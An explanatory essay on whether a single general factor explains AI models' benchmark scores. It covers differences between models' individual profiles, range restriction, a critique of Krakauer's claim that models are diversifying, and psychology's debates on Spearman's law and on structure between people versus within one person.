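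A competent office worker would probably not find it hard to ask for permission. This is only a guess without human scores on the same tasks, but it would be strange if most professionals did as badly as the models. Even the best earlier model got less than a tenth of the marks, so if the guess is right, the low scores were part of the models' shared profile, and a ranking of the models could not have revealed the problem.

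If every model scores zero on a task, the scores don't vary, so their correlation with scores on other tasks is undefined. A researcher would have to drop the task from the analysis. Tasks that all current models fail completely therefore cannot affect the general factor.

Only some of a leading model's failures are shared with other models of about the same level. If those models also fail on the same task, the failure is part of the shared profile, but if they mostly succeed, it is part of the leading model's own profile or is due to noise.

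### Models of equal rank with different strengths

Two models with the same average score can have different strengths and weaknesses, because scores above and below a model's average cancel out. A model that scores 80 in mathematics and 60 in law has the same average as one that scores 60 in mathematics and 80 in law.

Epoch AI publishes separate versions of its index for mathematics and software engineering, on the same scale as the general index. These come close to measuring models' own profiles directly. In Epoch AI's example, a model scores 160 in mathematics and 155 overall. It does as well on mathematics benchmarks as one would expect from a model with a general index of 160, and less well on other things. The scaling removes the shared profile, so the extra 5 points are part of the model's own profile. They do not mean that the model is better at mathematics than at other subjects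 by any human standard, because all models might be bad at mathematics and this one only less bad.

By this measure, Anthropic's Claude models tend to be better at software engineering and worse at mathematics than their general index would predict. Epoch AI found the software advantage across most generations of Claude, including recent ones. Noise is an unlikely explanation, because it would not repeatedly raise the same developer's results. The weakness in mathematics may be fading, since Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7 both scored within one point of their general index.

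The leading models of November 2026, GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2, tied on Epoch's general index, according to thezvi. But Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models and combines the results into its own index, found many differences between them in *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026). GPT-6.2 Astra did better at building interactive 3D scenes (1318 to 1271, in ratings by human graders), planning and acting in robotics tasks (79 to 75), and carrying out scientific research on a computer. Claude Fable 5.2 did better at physics reasoning and factual knowledge.

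A laboratory choosing between these two models would learn very little from their equal general indexes. It would want to know which one is better at its own work.

### When leading models change places

The subtraction for two models on one task also shows that the model with the lower level scores higher exactly when its advantage in p, plus any luck, is larger than its disadvantage in a. The shared profile cancels, so it cannot reverse their order, however uneven it is. In the table of models A to D, which have no profiles of their own, D scores highest on every task.

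A clear case comes from September 2026. Lee, in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, gives these values on Epoch's indices for the leading OpenAI and Anthropic models of that month:

| | General index | Software engineering | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 166 | 164 | −2 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 164 | 167 | +3 |

GPT-6 Astra leads by 2 points on the general index and trails by 3 in software engineering. The two models' own profiles for software, shown in the last column, differ by 5 points, which more than cancels the 2-point lead. GPT-6 Astra makes up for this in mathematics, where its index of 170 was the highest to that date. These differences probably understate the models' own profiles a little, because Epoch AI also counts the software and mathematics benchmarks towards the general index.

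Composite indices can also differ on which model is ahead overall. Artificial Analysis (2026) gave the same two models equal scores of 53 on its index in September. An index averages scores on a particular set of tests, so a model ranks higher if those tests happen to suit its strengths.

The newer models also change order from one test to another. Claude Fable 5.2 is first on the Artificial Analysis index, and GPT-6.2 Sol, OpenAI's cheaper model for everyday work, is 5 points below the second-placed GPT-6.2 Astra. Yet on Artificial Analysis's robotics test, GPT-6.2 Sol scored 78 and Claude Fable 5.2 scored 75. That test is an early version, and a 3-point difference may not mean much. Gemini 4 Carbon trails GPT-6 Astra by 4.3 points on FrontierSWE v2 but leads it by 12.5 on AutomationBench, in the figures above.

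Ordinary users' preferences reverse in much the same way. On the website Arena, people compare answers from two anonymous models and vote for the one they prefer. IT之家's *AI 大模型周榜* (2026), a weekly Chinese-language summary of the results, ranked Gemini 4 Carbon first overall in late November, with a rating of 1527, and Claude Fable 5.2 eighth, with 1502. For building the visible part of websites, Claude Fable 5.2 ranked first with 1822 and Gemini 4 Carbon fourth with 1769. Both gaps are larger than the stated margins of error. However, Claude Fable 5.2 ran at a different effort setting in each ranking, and votes measure what people like, not whether an answer is correct.

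Scores also depend on a model's settings. thezvi points out that Claude Fable 5.2 leads the Artificial Analysis index only at maximum effort, and that the leading models all tie at 62 one setting lower. The software around a model can have an even larger effect. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9 per cent on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar interactive puzzles, with an adapter OpenAI designed, but 62.7 per cent on the neutral version of the test software.

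Some claimed reversals therefore reflect the test conditions as much as the models. OpenAI put GPT-6.2 Astra 5.5 points ahead of Claude Fable 5.2 on Agents' Last Exam, a test of multi-step professional work. But IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026) notes that Astra's score covered all 122 tasks and Fable's only 113, because the leaderboard excluded nine tasks on which a fallback model was used. The two models also ran at different effort settings. Lee's comparison is more convincing because it combines several benchmarks and fits a consistent pattern in earlier Claude models.

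### Whether a strong factor makes models "general enough"

Someone could accept all this and still think a strong factor is good enough in practice. Employers hire graduates partly on their overall marks, without knowing all their weak subjects. If a model's index is high, perhaps its own profile and the shared profile matter little.

The factor predicts well which of two models will do better when their levels differ greatly. In the calculation above, a model with an expected lead of 20 points does worse on a given test only about one time in eighty. Someone who needs one model for a wide mixture of work, and knows nothing else about the candidates, should choose the one with the highest index.

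The factor can also help predict actual scores when combined with information about the test. Epoch AI fits S-shaped curves, now using data from 59 benchmarks and 264 models. Each curve includes its benchmark's difficulty, which restores the shared profile, so the curves can be used to identify benchmarks that models of a certain level usually fail.

But a new kind of task has no curve, and the index alone cannot provide one. A hospital that wants to use a model on its own records, or a company that wants to use one on its own software, usually has this problem. Even when a curve exists, it gives the same prediction for every model with the same index, so it misses strengths and weaknesses particular to one model. GPT-6.2 Astra came first on GDPx, yet Kan and colleagues call it bad at software engineering, which is one of the eleven fields.

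Averages over many kinds of work hide similar differences when a developer replaces one model with another. OpenAI's *The demand for frontier intelligence* reports that GPT-5.6 did better than GPT-5.5 overall on a benchmark of professional tasks, but the gains varied when the tasks were grouped by business department, such as engineering or marketing. Departments with larger gains tended to shift more of their requests to OpenAI's strongest models. The correlation was 0.34 across 19 departments, which is small enough to be chance, so this is weak evidence that customers respond to a model's strengths in particular kinds of work and not just to its overall ability.

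An employer knows roughly what graduates with good marks can do, including many things that no examination covers, because people's strengths and weaknesses are familiar. Nobody knows AI models as well, and their shared profile of strengths and weaknesses differs from the human one. The factor cannot establish that a model has the abilities that would normally accompany similar results in a person, so a high rank among models is not a reason to expect them.

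A strong factor also does not show that any model is good. If every score in the table of models A to D were halved, all the correlations would still be 1 and the factor would still explain 100 per cent of the variance, but the best model would score only 45 in mathematics and 17.5 on clocks. Whether a model is "general enough" depends on how it compares with some standard of work, and researchers have to measure that separately.

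Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None met the standard that Epoch AI expects of an employee, not even Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, the top two models on its index. One small research organisation's work is a narrow sample, and other employers might have easier tasks or lower standards. But the test gives direct evidence of whether the models are good enough for a particular job, and a high position on the index does not.

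## Why the factor's strength depends on which models are compared

The factor's share of the variance depends on how widely the models' levels vary, so adding or dropping models can change the share even if no individual model changes. Krakauer found that the share fell as newer models came out and took this as a sign that AI is diversifying. Accepting that interpretation requires ruling out other causes, such as a change in the spread of levels.

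### Range restriction

Suppose that the overall levels of a large set of models have a standard deviation of 19 points, and that the remainders (own profiles and noise) have one of 6.3 points. The variances are 361 and about 40, so the factor's share is

361 / (361 + 40) = 0.90

Now drop the weaker models and keep a group of leaders whose levels have a standard deviation of only 5 points. They are the same models with the same scores, so their remainders are still about 6.3 points:

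25 / (25 + 40) = 0.38

The share has fallen from 90 to 38 per cent, and no model has changed. Statisticians call this effect range restriction.

*Do These LLM Benchmarks Agree?* (Perlitz, Gera and colleagues, 2024) found the same effect in real scores from more than 50 benchmarks and 200 models. The paper measures agreement with Kendall's tau, which is 1 if two benchmarks put every pair of models in the same order and 0 if they agree on only half the pairs. Benchmarks agreed less on groups of models that were neighbours in the ranking than on random groups of the same size, and the difference was larger for smaller groups. Different benchmarks almost never put the top three models in the same order. The scores date from before February 2024, but the arithmetic behind the effect applies to any set of models.

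Small groups also give unstable results. In the same study, the agreement between two popular benchmarks ranged from about 0.65 to 0.99, depending on the number of models compared. Perlitz and colleagues recommend using at least ten models, preferably chosen at random from the whole range.

### Saturated tests, time trends and the choice of tests

A test is saturated when nearly all the models get nearly everything right. Their scores are then so close together that much of the remaining variation is random error, and standardising the scores magnifies this error along with the real differences. If the true scores and the random error each have a standard deviation of 1.5 points, half the variance is noise. A correlation with another test that would otherwise be 0.90 then falls to 0.90 × √0.5, or about 0.64.

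A hard test can also be imprecise for strong models. *Dimensionality and Measurement Precision in HLE's Multiple-Choice Subset* (2026) analyses the answers of 29 models to 428 questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard expert questions. One factor dominated, but the test was much less precise for models of above-average ability. The engineering questions best separated the strong models but made up only 4 per cent of the total.

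Including models from a longer period usually strengthens the factor. Epoch AI points out that models released years apart perform differently on almost any task, so benchmarks with results from a long period correlate more highly. Pooling old and new models widens the range of ability levels, while dropping weak models has the opposite effect.

The choice of tests also matters, even among tests meant to measure similar things. In Perlitz and colleagues' data, Alpaca v2, which grades replies to instructions, had an agreement of 0.82 with one benchmark of general quality and 0.57 with another. A wide range of models doesn't guarantee a single factor either. Burnell and colleagues' 2023 study found three factors across 29 models that ranged from 410 million to 530 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). According to *Quantifying construct validity in large language model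 evaluations*, the largest of those factors accounted for 33 per cent of the shared variance.

### The rise and fall that Krakauer reports

Krakauer's table records scores on 14 benchmarks for 39 models released between February 2019 and December 2025. He reports that 42 per cent of its cells are filled, but his count of 246 out of 546 works out to 45 per cent. Eight of the benchmarks had enough models in common to compare, and all 28 correlations between them were positive, averaging 0.82.

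His main analysis used the 19 models with scores on all five tests: MMLU, GSM8K, MATH (competition mathematics), HumanEval (short programming tasks) and GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science). The first component explained 90 per cent of the variance.

Later models are better at nearly everything, so Krakauer also removed the time trend. He fitted a straight line to each test's scores by release date and kept each model's distance above or below the line. All ten correlations between these distances were positive, averaging 0.71, and the first component explained 77 per cent of the variance.

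Finally, he divided the models into four periods. GPQA Diamond had too few scores for some of them, so this comparison uses the other four tests:

| Period | Models | Average correlation | First component's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2019 to February 2023 | 3 | 0.72 | 79% |
| March 2023 to March 2024 | 8 | 0.90 | 92% |
| April to September 2024 | 7 | 0.73 | 80% |
| From September 2024 | 4 | 0.43 | 64% |

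With all five tests, the share in the two middle periods fell from 92 to 77 per cent, with seven models in each.

Krakauer attributes the peak to the leading companies all training larger models on more data in 2023, so that their models improved on all tests together. Companies then began to specialise, for example by training models to reason at length before answering, to use tools such as web search, or to write code. He concludes that the dimensions of capability are expanding and that the trend is "not toward AGI".

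### Whether the fall shows diversification

The last period contains four models, too few to establish a second factor. Four models can vary in at most three independent ways, so there are at most three components. The total variance for four tests is 4, and the first component accounts for 64 per cent of it, or 2.56. That leaves 1.44 for the other two, less than the 1.88 that Krakauer reports for the second alone. His ratio between the first two components implies about 1.4 for the second.

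With so few models, components as large as 1.4 easily arise by chance, even though 1.4 is above 1, a common threshold for keeping a component. When Krakauer ran a parallel analysis on the seven models from the third period, shuffling their scores 10,000 times, the first component reached 64 per cent or more in one in twenty shuffles. Chance results are usually more extreme with four models than with seven, so the 64 per cent in the last period is weak evidence even for one factor. Krakauer accepts that parallel analysis cannot be used on four models and calls the second factor a descriptive observation.

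The fall from 92 to 80 per cent is better supported, but still uncertain. A single correlation of 0.73 estimated from seven models has a 95 per cent confidence interval of about −0.05 to 0.96. For a correlation of 0.90 from eight models, the interval is 0.53 to 0.98. An average of six correlations is less uncertain than a single one, but all six come from the same few models. The shuffling tests show that the first component in each of these periods was larger than expected by chance, but they do not test whether the two components differed in strength.

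If the fall is real, range restriction could have produced it without any new specialisation, because the models would only have to become more similar in overall level. If the standard deviation of the remainders stayed at 6.3 points while that of the levels fell from 19 to 10.4 to 5.5 points, the average correlations would be 0.90, 0.73 and 0.43, the same as in the last three periods.

Krakauer does not report how widely levels varied in each period, but there are signs that the range was wide at the peak. The 2023–24 period includes both the weakest of his 19 models, Llama 2 70B Chat, and GPT-4, which is 58 points higher on his 100-point scale of general ability. That period also lasted thirteen months, compared with six for the next. He argues that time cannot explain the fall because there is almost no trend within six months. But he also estimates that MATH scores rose by 34 points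 a year, or about 37 points over the longer period and 17 over the shorter one.

Saturation would work in the same direction, because it leaves strong models less room to differ. Average scores on the five tests rose from 59 to 80 per cent between the two periods, and Krakauer estimates that MMLU levels off at about 94 per cent.

The drop from 90 to 77 per cent after removing the time trend has a similar explanation. Removing the trend means comparing models with others of their own date, which cover a narrower range, so the lower figure is not evidence that the factor weakened. The trend accounted for between 47 per cent of the variance (on GSM8K) and 72 per cent (on GPQA Diamond). If 60 per cent is typical and the trend reflects only overall level, removing it should reduce the factor's share to about 75 per cent, close to the observed 77.

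Krakauer has other evidence for a change, but it is weaker. When he added the models one at a time in order of release, the share on four tests stayed above 90 per cent and ended at 93.3. A statistical test placed a change in early 2024, but he notes that successive steps share nearly all their models, which the test does not allow for. He also emphasises that the five-test factor changed direction by 6.4 degrees when the Chinese model DeepSeek V3 joined the set. This is a very small turn, since the cosine of the angle is 0.994 and would be 1 for identical weights. He reports that his estimate of the effective number of dimensions rises to 1.9 by the end, but elsewhere he gives 1.23 for the same 19 models, which is the value his component variances imply.

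The general factor's share of the variance in scores is a ratio, so it falls if models' individual patterns of strengths and weaknesses become more varied or if their overall levels become more similar. To support Krakauer's explanation, one would have to show that the parts of the scores not explained by overall level had grown in points. The comparison would have to use models with the same range of levels in each period and tests that none of them had nearly mastered.

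### Why the leftover correlations are negative

Krakauer also subtracted the first component from the scores on the five tests and correlated what was left. Seven of the ten correlations were negative, with an average of −0.24. He infers that, apart from the general factor, there are trade-offs in which getting better at one thing makes a model worse at another.

But subtracting the component produces negative correlations by itself. Suppose there are K tests with equal weights on the component. Removing it then means subtracting each model's average z-score from each of its z-scores:

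uⱼ = zⱼ − (z₁ + z₂ + … + z_K) / K

Here uⱼ is what is left of the model's score on test j. These leftovers always add up to zero, because a model's distances above its own average cancel its distances below it. A sum that is zero for every model has no variance. The variance of a sum is also equal to the variances of its parts plus the covariances between them. If every leftover has variance v, and the average correlation between two different leftovers is r̄, then

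Kv + K(K − 1)v r̄ = 0

r̄ = −1 / (K − 1)

For five tests, r̄ is −0.25. The weights in Krakauer's analysis were almost equal, between 0.44 and 0.46, and any set of scores with such weights would give a value close to his −0.24. The small difference can arise because the leftovers need not all have the same variance.

Psychologists know this result from questionnaires that make people rank statements about themselves, where a higher score on one trait requires a lower score on another. *The Motivational Value Systems Questionnaire (MVSQ)* gives the same formula for the average correlation between such scores. Brain researchers have a related problem, because removing the whole brain's average signal can create spurious negative correlations between regions (*Correcting for Blood Arrival Time in Global Mean Regression Enhances Functional Connectivity*).

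The formula fixes only the average correlation, so the individual correlations can still be informative. After subtraction, MATH and GPQA Diamond correlated at +0.59, and GSM8K and HumanEval at +0.53, while GSM8K and GPQA Diamond correlated at −0.80. Krakauer interprets this pattern as two groups of tests, one that requires reasoning and one that requires carrying out a procedure.

The grouping also appears in the scores with the time trend removed, where nothing forces the correlations to be negative. GSM8K and HumanEval have the highest correlation, at 0.90, and GSM8K and GPQA Diamond the lowest, at 0.47. The two groups may well be real, though they could reflect the tests' difficulty as much as the kinds of skill tested, because weaker models improve first on easy tests and stronger ones on hard tests. But even the lowest correlation is positive, the opposite of what a trade-off would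 produce. A model that was unusually good at school arithmetic for its release date also tended to be unusually good at graduate-level science.

Krakauer also argues that the trade-offs are genuine because four of the six pairs on the shorter battery kept the same sign in both middle periods, all of them negative. But with four tests, the formula gives an average of −0.33 in each period, so we would expect most pairs to be negative both times.

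### What survives

Krakauer's best-supported finding is that there is a general factor. After he removes the time trend, the first component is still far larger than the one shuffled scores produce, and no second component is above chance. The factor also appears among models released within a few months of each other. Steady progress over the years therefore cannot fully explain why the tests correlate.

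Larger sets of models from 2026 also have a strong factor. In Zhu's data, the first component had a variance of 9.53, while the largest component in random data rarely exceeded 1.79. Zhu's share of 79.4 per cent and the 75 per cent in *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* are both above 64 per cent, so they do not suggest a continuing decline. They cannot rule one out, because the tests and models are different.

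A second dimension may still exist, such as the borderline one Epoch AI found, but the four models in Krakauer's last period add little evidence for it.

### Spearman's law of diminishing returns

Psychologists have argued for almost a century about whether the general factor is weaker among abler people. Spearman found that the average correlation between tests was 0.47 in a group of normal ability and 0.78 in a group of low ability. He compared this to diminishing returns in economics, reasoning that the more general ability people already have, the less they gain from a further increase. The claim became known as Spearman's law of diminishing returns.

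One proposed explanation is that a weakness in some central mental process limits all other abilities, so people with that weakness do poorly on every test. People without it can be good at some things and less good at others, so on this account abler people really do have more varied profiles. According to *Do Cognitive–Achievement Relations Vary by General Ability Level?*, this explanation predicts that the general factor will leave more variance unexplained in the abler group. Krakauer's explanation for AI depends on the same being true of newer models.

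Some large studies support the law. *Diminishing returns as a function of the association between within-individual average performance* (Sorjonen, Madison and Melin, 2021) describes one that divided 10,535 Irish schoolchildren by their scores on a verbal reasoning test. The first component of seven other tests accounted for 43.6 per cent of the variance among low scorers and 36.2 per cent among high scorers. But *Scant evidence for Spearman's law of diminishing returns in middle childhood* (Arden and Plomin, 2007) found that in British twins aged 7, 9 and 10 the difference was in the predicted direction but mostly not statistically significant.

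One of the main objections, raised by the psychologist Arthur Jensen, is that abler groups usually vary less in ability, which is range restriction. Sorjonen and colleagues suggest that tests with a ceiling can also distort the results, and they found similar statistical effects in Olympic decathlon scores and people's incomes. *Diminishing returns as a function of disturbance* (Sorjonen and Melin, 2020) showed in a simulation that illness or low motivation among some test-takers can produce an apparent law of diminishing returns. A few people who do badly on every test because they are ill end up in the low group and raise the correlations between tests in that group.

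In 1995, Fogarty and Stankov gave harder problems to the abler group and easier ones to the less able group. The abler group then had the higher correlations, the opposite of what the law predicts. This suggests the law may come partly from giving everyone the same tests, though one experiment cannot settle the question.

Hernández-Orallo (2019), in *AI Generality and Spearman's Law of Diminishing Returns*, asked whether the law holds for AI. He first analysed 23 programs from a 2015 video-game competition that played 49 games at five levels each. The average correlation between these 245 tasks was only 0.106, so there was hardly any general factor. When he grouped the programs by ability, the correlations did not clearly fall as ability rose. They mostly followed how much performance varied within each group.

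He then matched the tasks to the programs, comparing better programs on harder tasks. This time the correlations rose slightly with ability, but the rise was statistically significant in only two of the six ways he divided the programs.

His other experiment used hundreds of tiny, randomly generated programs in simple artificial worlds. Each world was a row of cells that changed by a fixed rule. At first the programs earned points in every world for being near cells containing a 1. The average correlation was 0.125, perhaps only because a program that produced 1s did well almost everywhere. When half of the worlds rewarded 0s instead, and the programs could detect their rewards, the average correlation fell to 0.004. It again rose very slightly when difficulty was matched to ability.

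Hernández-Orallo concludes that diminishing returns did not appear in either case. He suggests the reverse might hold for AI, with a stronger factor among more capable systems on tests of suitable difficulty, but says his data do not establish it. All of these programs were weak, so they are poor evidence about today's language models. The method is more useful than the result, because a fair comparison of older and newer language models would also need tests matched to ability.

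### Whether a falling share means narrower models

Even if the share has fallen, individual models may not have become narrower. Suppose that four old models score 10, 40, 60 and 90 in mathematics and, in the same order, 20, 30, 70 and 80 in coding. The correlation is 0.94, and the first component's share is 97 per cent. Four new models score 95, 95, 93 and 93 in mathematics and 95, 93, 95 and 93 in coding. Their correlation is zero, so the share is 50 per cent, the minimum for two tests. Yet every new model is better than every old one at both subjects, and each new model's two scores differ by at most 2 points, while each old model's differ by 10.

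Models can also become narrower while the share stays the same. For example, subtracting 20 points from every old model's coding score would leave the correlation at 0.94.

A model's profile can also become more uneven without the model becoming narrower. If a model scores 70 on every test and then gains 20 points in mathematics, its profile is more uneven, but it has not lost any ability. If many models made such gains in different subjects, the factor would probably weaken even though each model could do more. Krakauer could therefore be right that AI models are diversifying, while each model is also getting broader. Testing whether each model is getting broader requires measuring how much of a fixed range of tasks it can do, which the factor's share does not measure.

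## Differences between people and structure within one person

Psychologists have argued for decades about what a factor found across many people implies about any one of them. They usually test a large group once and analyse how its members differ. In *The Theoretical Status of Latent Variables* (2003), Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden argue that a factor model of these differences does not support claims about one person without further assumptions, although people naturally describe the results that way. Their example is the claim that Einstein could not have arrived at E = mc² without his extraordinary intelligence.

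### Two readings of the same probability

Part of their argument concerns what the probabilities in such a model mean. John, an imaginary man, is two standard deviations below average in intelligence, and the model gives him a 0.70 probability of answering "2 + 2" correctly. This could mean that John would get the sum right on about 70 per cent of attempts, or that 70 per cent of people at his level always get it right and the rest never do. A single round of testing cannot distinguish between these possibilities, because both produce a 70 per cent success rate in the group.

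To find out which is true of John, psychologists would have to ask him the same question many times and wipe his memory after each attempt. Nobody can do this with a person, so to apply the model to John, they have to assume that it holds within each member of the group as well as across the group, an assumption they call local homogeneity. The model can fit the group's scores well even if this assumption is false, so a good fit doesn't test it.

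Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden accept that differences between people in a factor may cause differences in their test scores. This claim is about groups of people at different levels of the factor, and it meets the usual criteria for causation. It is harder to defend the claim that one person's level of the factor causes that person's scores, because a cause has to vary along with its effect, and the standard model treats each person's level as a constant.

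According to Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden, the sentence "If Einstein had been less intelligent, he would have scored lower" really compares two people, though it sounds like a statement about Einstein. The model contains no information about how Einstein's mind would have to change for him to have John's level of intelligence, or what would happen to his scores if it did.

Einstein could reach a higher library shelf if he wore platform shoes, and a taller person in his place could reach it too. Because the two changes have the same effect, we can use differences in height between people to infer what would happen if Einstein himself were taller. Intelligence might work the same way, but someone would have to show it.

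They also describe how Einstein might continue the series 1, 1, 2, 3, 5, 8. He reads the item, holds the numbers in working memory, tries a few rules, notices that each number is the sum of the previous two, and writes 13. This account includes perception, memory and insight, but not general intelligence. This is not a strong argument by itself, because a turn-by-turn description of a car journey could also leave out the engine's power, even though the power matters.

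They argue more convincingly that people at the same level may use different processes. John might fail a puzzle because he cannot remember a series of patterns, while Peter, who is equally intelligent, fails it because he cannot imagine a shape rotating. John and Peter's shared value on the factor would then stand for two different processes, unlike a thermometer reading, which stands for the same physical process wherever one takes it.

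### When the relation reverses

Two variables can even have opposite relations between people and within each of them. Borsboom, Kievit and colleagues (2009), in *The Two Disciplines of Scientific Psychology*, use a hypothetical example about coffee and neuroticism, which is roughly a tendency to worry and get upset. Drinking more coffee might make everyone more neurotic, even though the people who drink the most are the least neurotic. Here are some invented figures, with cups of coffee first and a neuroticism score second:

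| | Day 1 | Day 2 | Day 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joe | 1 cup, 8 | 2 cups, 9 | 3 cups, 10 |
| Jane | 4 cups, 5 | 5 cups, 6 | 6 cups, 7 |
| John | 7 cups, 2 | 8 cups, 3 | 9 cups, 4 |

Each extra cup goes with one extra point along any row, so the correlation within each person is +1, but the correlation down any column is −1. A researcher who tested all three people on day 2 would find a perfect negative correlation, and Jane would be wrong to take it as a reason to drink more coffee. Testing a thousand more people like these on the same day would show the same negative correlation.

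This is a case of Simpson's paradox, in which a relation that holds within every subgroup reverses in the whole population. Godman and Bellander give a real example in *Latent Variables, Psychological Constructs, and The Prospect of Scientific Kinds in Psychology*. A person becomes less accurate when writing faster, but people who write faster than others are generally more accurate, which psychologists attribute to their mental abilities. Positive correlations across AI models are likewise compatible with trade-offs within each model, although Krakauer's data are not evidence of such trade-offs.

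Some statements about populations have no meaning for a single person. If genetic differences account for 80 per cent of the variation in people's height, it does not follow that someone two metres tall owes 1.60 metres to genes and 40 centimetres to the environment. Borsboom, Kievit and colleagues imagine an epidemic that kills everyone but one person. The survivor's height and genes are unchanged, but height no longer varies, so the 80 per cent figure has no meaning.

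Likewise, the share of variance that a general factor explains across AI models has no meaning for any one of them.

### Ergodicity

Borsboom, Kievit and colleagues use ergodicity as the condition for drawing conclusions about one level from the other, an idea they take from a 2004 paper by the psychologist Peter Molenaar. Under ergodicity, testing a very large number of people on one day would give scores with the same averages, spread and correlations as testing one person on a very large number of days.

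The structure of differences between people matches the structure within one person only if two conditions hold. Everyone's scores must change over time according to the same laws, so that any person could stand in for any other (homogeneity). Each person's statistical characteristics, such as the average score, must also stay constant over time (stationarity).

Learning and ageing violate stationarity, because they change a person's average. Lasting differences between people violate homogeneity. If one person in five had an IQ above 115, ergodicity would require each person to score above 115 on one day in five, which does not happen. Full ergodicity is therefore impossible for intelligence, and it is unsurprising when a study finds that it fails.

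A weaker correspondence is still possible, in which people have different average scores but each person's abilities rise and fall together with the same loadings as in the group. Borsboom, Kievit and colleagues suggest that this would happen if the same structure held within every person and people's average scores differed only because of differences in the underlying factors.

Molenaar and his colleagues simulated people with different individual structures, some with one factor and others with as many as four. A single factor still fitted the differences between them, so the factor analysis of the group did not reveal that their individual structures differed. In another simulation, Molenaar gave each simulated person a factor score from the group analysis and compared it with scores from that person's own data over time. The correlations were low, and some were negative.

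The reverse inference also fails. Even if one factor governs everyone's changes over time, the differences between people can have almost any structure. As the coffee table shows, correlations between people depend heavily on their averages, while correlations within a person depend only on departures from that person's average. The averages don't determine the departures, nor do the departures determine the averages.

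### Three kinds of construct

A psychological construct is an attribute such as anxiety or intelligence that researchers infer from behaviour. Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden classify constructs by what happens to them inside the individual.

A construct is locally homogeneous if the dimension on which people differ from each other is also the one on which each person changes over time. Arousal may be an example. Someone's alert and drowsy hours could differ in the same way that an alert person differs from a drowsy one. If so, researchers could use a study of many people to test ideas about what happens within each of them.

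Locally heterogeneous constructs have a clear structure between people, but their structure within a person differs from one person to the next. Psychological distress, for example, might be a single dimension in one person, with every symptom rising and falling together, and several separate dimensions in another. A distress score would still place both people on a common scale, but it would not describe the same thing in each.

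A locally irrelevant construct differs between people but does not vary within any one person. Extraversion would be locally irrelevant if it were perfectly stable. Repeated tests of one person would then differ only through random error, and because the errors on different questions would be unrelated, a factor analysis of that person's answers would find no factor. A locally irrelevant construct can still be useful, since a stable trait can predict a great deal.

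Real traits may not fit the category that theory suggests. Godman and Bellander describe a study in which 22 people repeatedly answered a questionnaire on the "Big Five" personality traits, such as extraversion. One factor could be enough to describe one person's answers, while another person's could require three. This looks more like variation between people than perfect stability.

If general intelligence is as stable as psychologists usually assume, it should be locally irrelevant, meaning that it doesn't explain changes in one person's performance over time. Even Arthur Jensen, a leading defender of the general factor, wrote that it "could never have been discovered with N = 1", that is, by studying one person. But a person's test scores do fluctuate. *Within-Individual Variation in Cognitive Performance Is Not Noise* (Vaughan and Birney, 2023) cites research on tasks such as vocabulary,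 reasoning and memory in which scores typically varied about half as much within people as between them. That is enough variation to study if researchers test the same people often enough.

### One hundred days of tests

*Within-person structures of daily cognitive performance differ from between-person structures* (Schmiedek, Lövdén and colleagues, 2020) reports results from the COGITO study, in which 101 adults aged 20 to 31 performed nine tasks on about 100 days over roughly six months. Three tasks measured perceptual speed. In one of these, people judged whether two strings of digits were identical. Three measured episodic memory, for example by having people recall a list of 36 words in order. The other three measured working memory, and one of them required people to keep four numbers in mind while adding to and subtracting from them.

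For each participant, Schmiedek and colleagues correlated scores on the nine tasks across days. A positive correlation between two tasks means that the person tended to do better than usual on both on the same day. The between-person correlations came from longer test sessions before and after the daily ones.

They compared the two kinds of structure using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the information lost by using one pattern of correlations to describe data that follow the other, added up in both directions. It is zero for identical patterns and has no maximum. For example, if there were only two tasks, and they correlated at 0.70 between people and not at all within a person, the divergence would be 0.96.

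The average divergence between a participant's own structure and the between-person structure was 5.90. Some other values help to interpret this number:

| Comparison with the between-person structure | Divergence |
|---|---|
| Expected from chance if a person's daily scores followed the same structure | 0.85 |
| The same structure with the three abilities made independent | 0.80 |
| Average participant in the study | 5.90 |
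| The same structure with the three abilities merged into one | 11.36 |

Chance does not plausibly explain a divergence of 5.90. Even for the participant closest to the between-person structure, the 95 per cent confidence interval ran from 1.93 to 4.03. A weaker general factor is also unlikely to be the only difference, because removing every link between the three abilities would produce a divergence of only 0.80. In one participant whose divergence was close to the average, speed and working memory were more strongly correlated over time than they are across people, and the episodic memory tasks were less strongly correlated with one another.

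The participants also differed from one another, by an average of 6.84, so homogeneity did not hold either. Researchers therefore had no single within-person structure to use in place of the between-person one.

Over half a year people improve with practice, which can make scores on all the tasks rise together. Schmiedek and colleagues therefore estimated each person's long-term trend by smoothing their scores over time, subtracted it, and repeated the analysis on the short-term ups and downs that remained. The average divergence from the between-person structure barely changed, at 5.67, but the general factor became much harder to see.

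The sum of the nine tasks' weights on the first principal component measures how evenly the tasks contribute to it. The squares of the weights must add up to 1, so nine equal positive weights would each be one-third and add up to 3. A component made of a single task would have a sum of 1. The sums were 2.93 between people, an average of 2.08 within people, and only 1.06 within people after detrending. Between people, all nine tasks contributed almost equally. In the short-term fluctuations that remained after detrending, some tasks had much larger weights than others, or even weights of opposite sign.

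These sums measure how evenly the tasks contribute to the component, not how much variance it explains. When the correlations are weak, chance also strongly influences the weights. A sum of 1.06 therefore means there was little sign of performance rising and falling together across tasks, not that one task dominated everybody's results.

Schmiedek and colleagues predicted each person's score on each task on each day from the same person's other eight scores that day, making about 90,000 predictions in all. With the trend removed, weights taken from the between-person correlations did no better on almost all the tasks than predicting that the person would score their own average every day, and sometimes did worse.

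Weights from the person's own correlations worked best. Part of that advantage was probably automatic, because the weights came from the same days they were used to predict. Fitting eight predictors to roughly 100 days of pure noise would appear to explain about 8 per cent of the variation. This problem does not affect the finding that the between-person weights failed.

The structures between and within people were similar in some ways. When Schmiedek and colleagues averaged the participants' correlations and fitted a factor model, working memory was indistinguishable from the general factor in both. Perceptual speed was less consistent, with a loading on the general factor of 0.27 between people, 0.55 within them, and −0.06 within them after detrending.

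### What daily fluctuation can show

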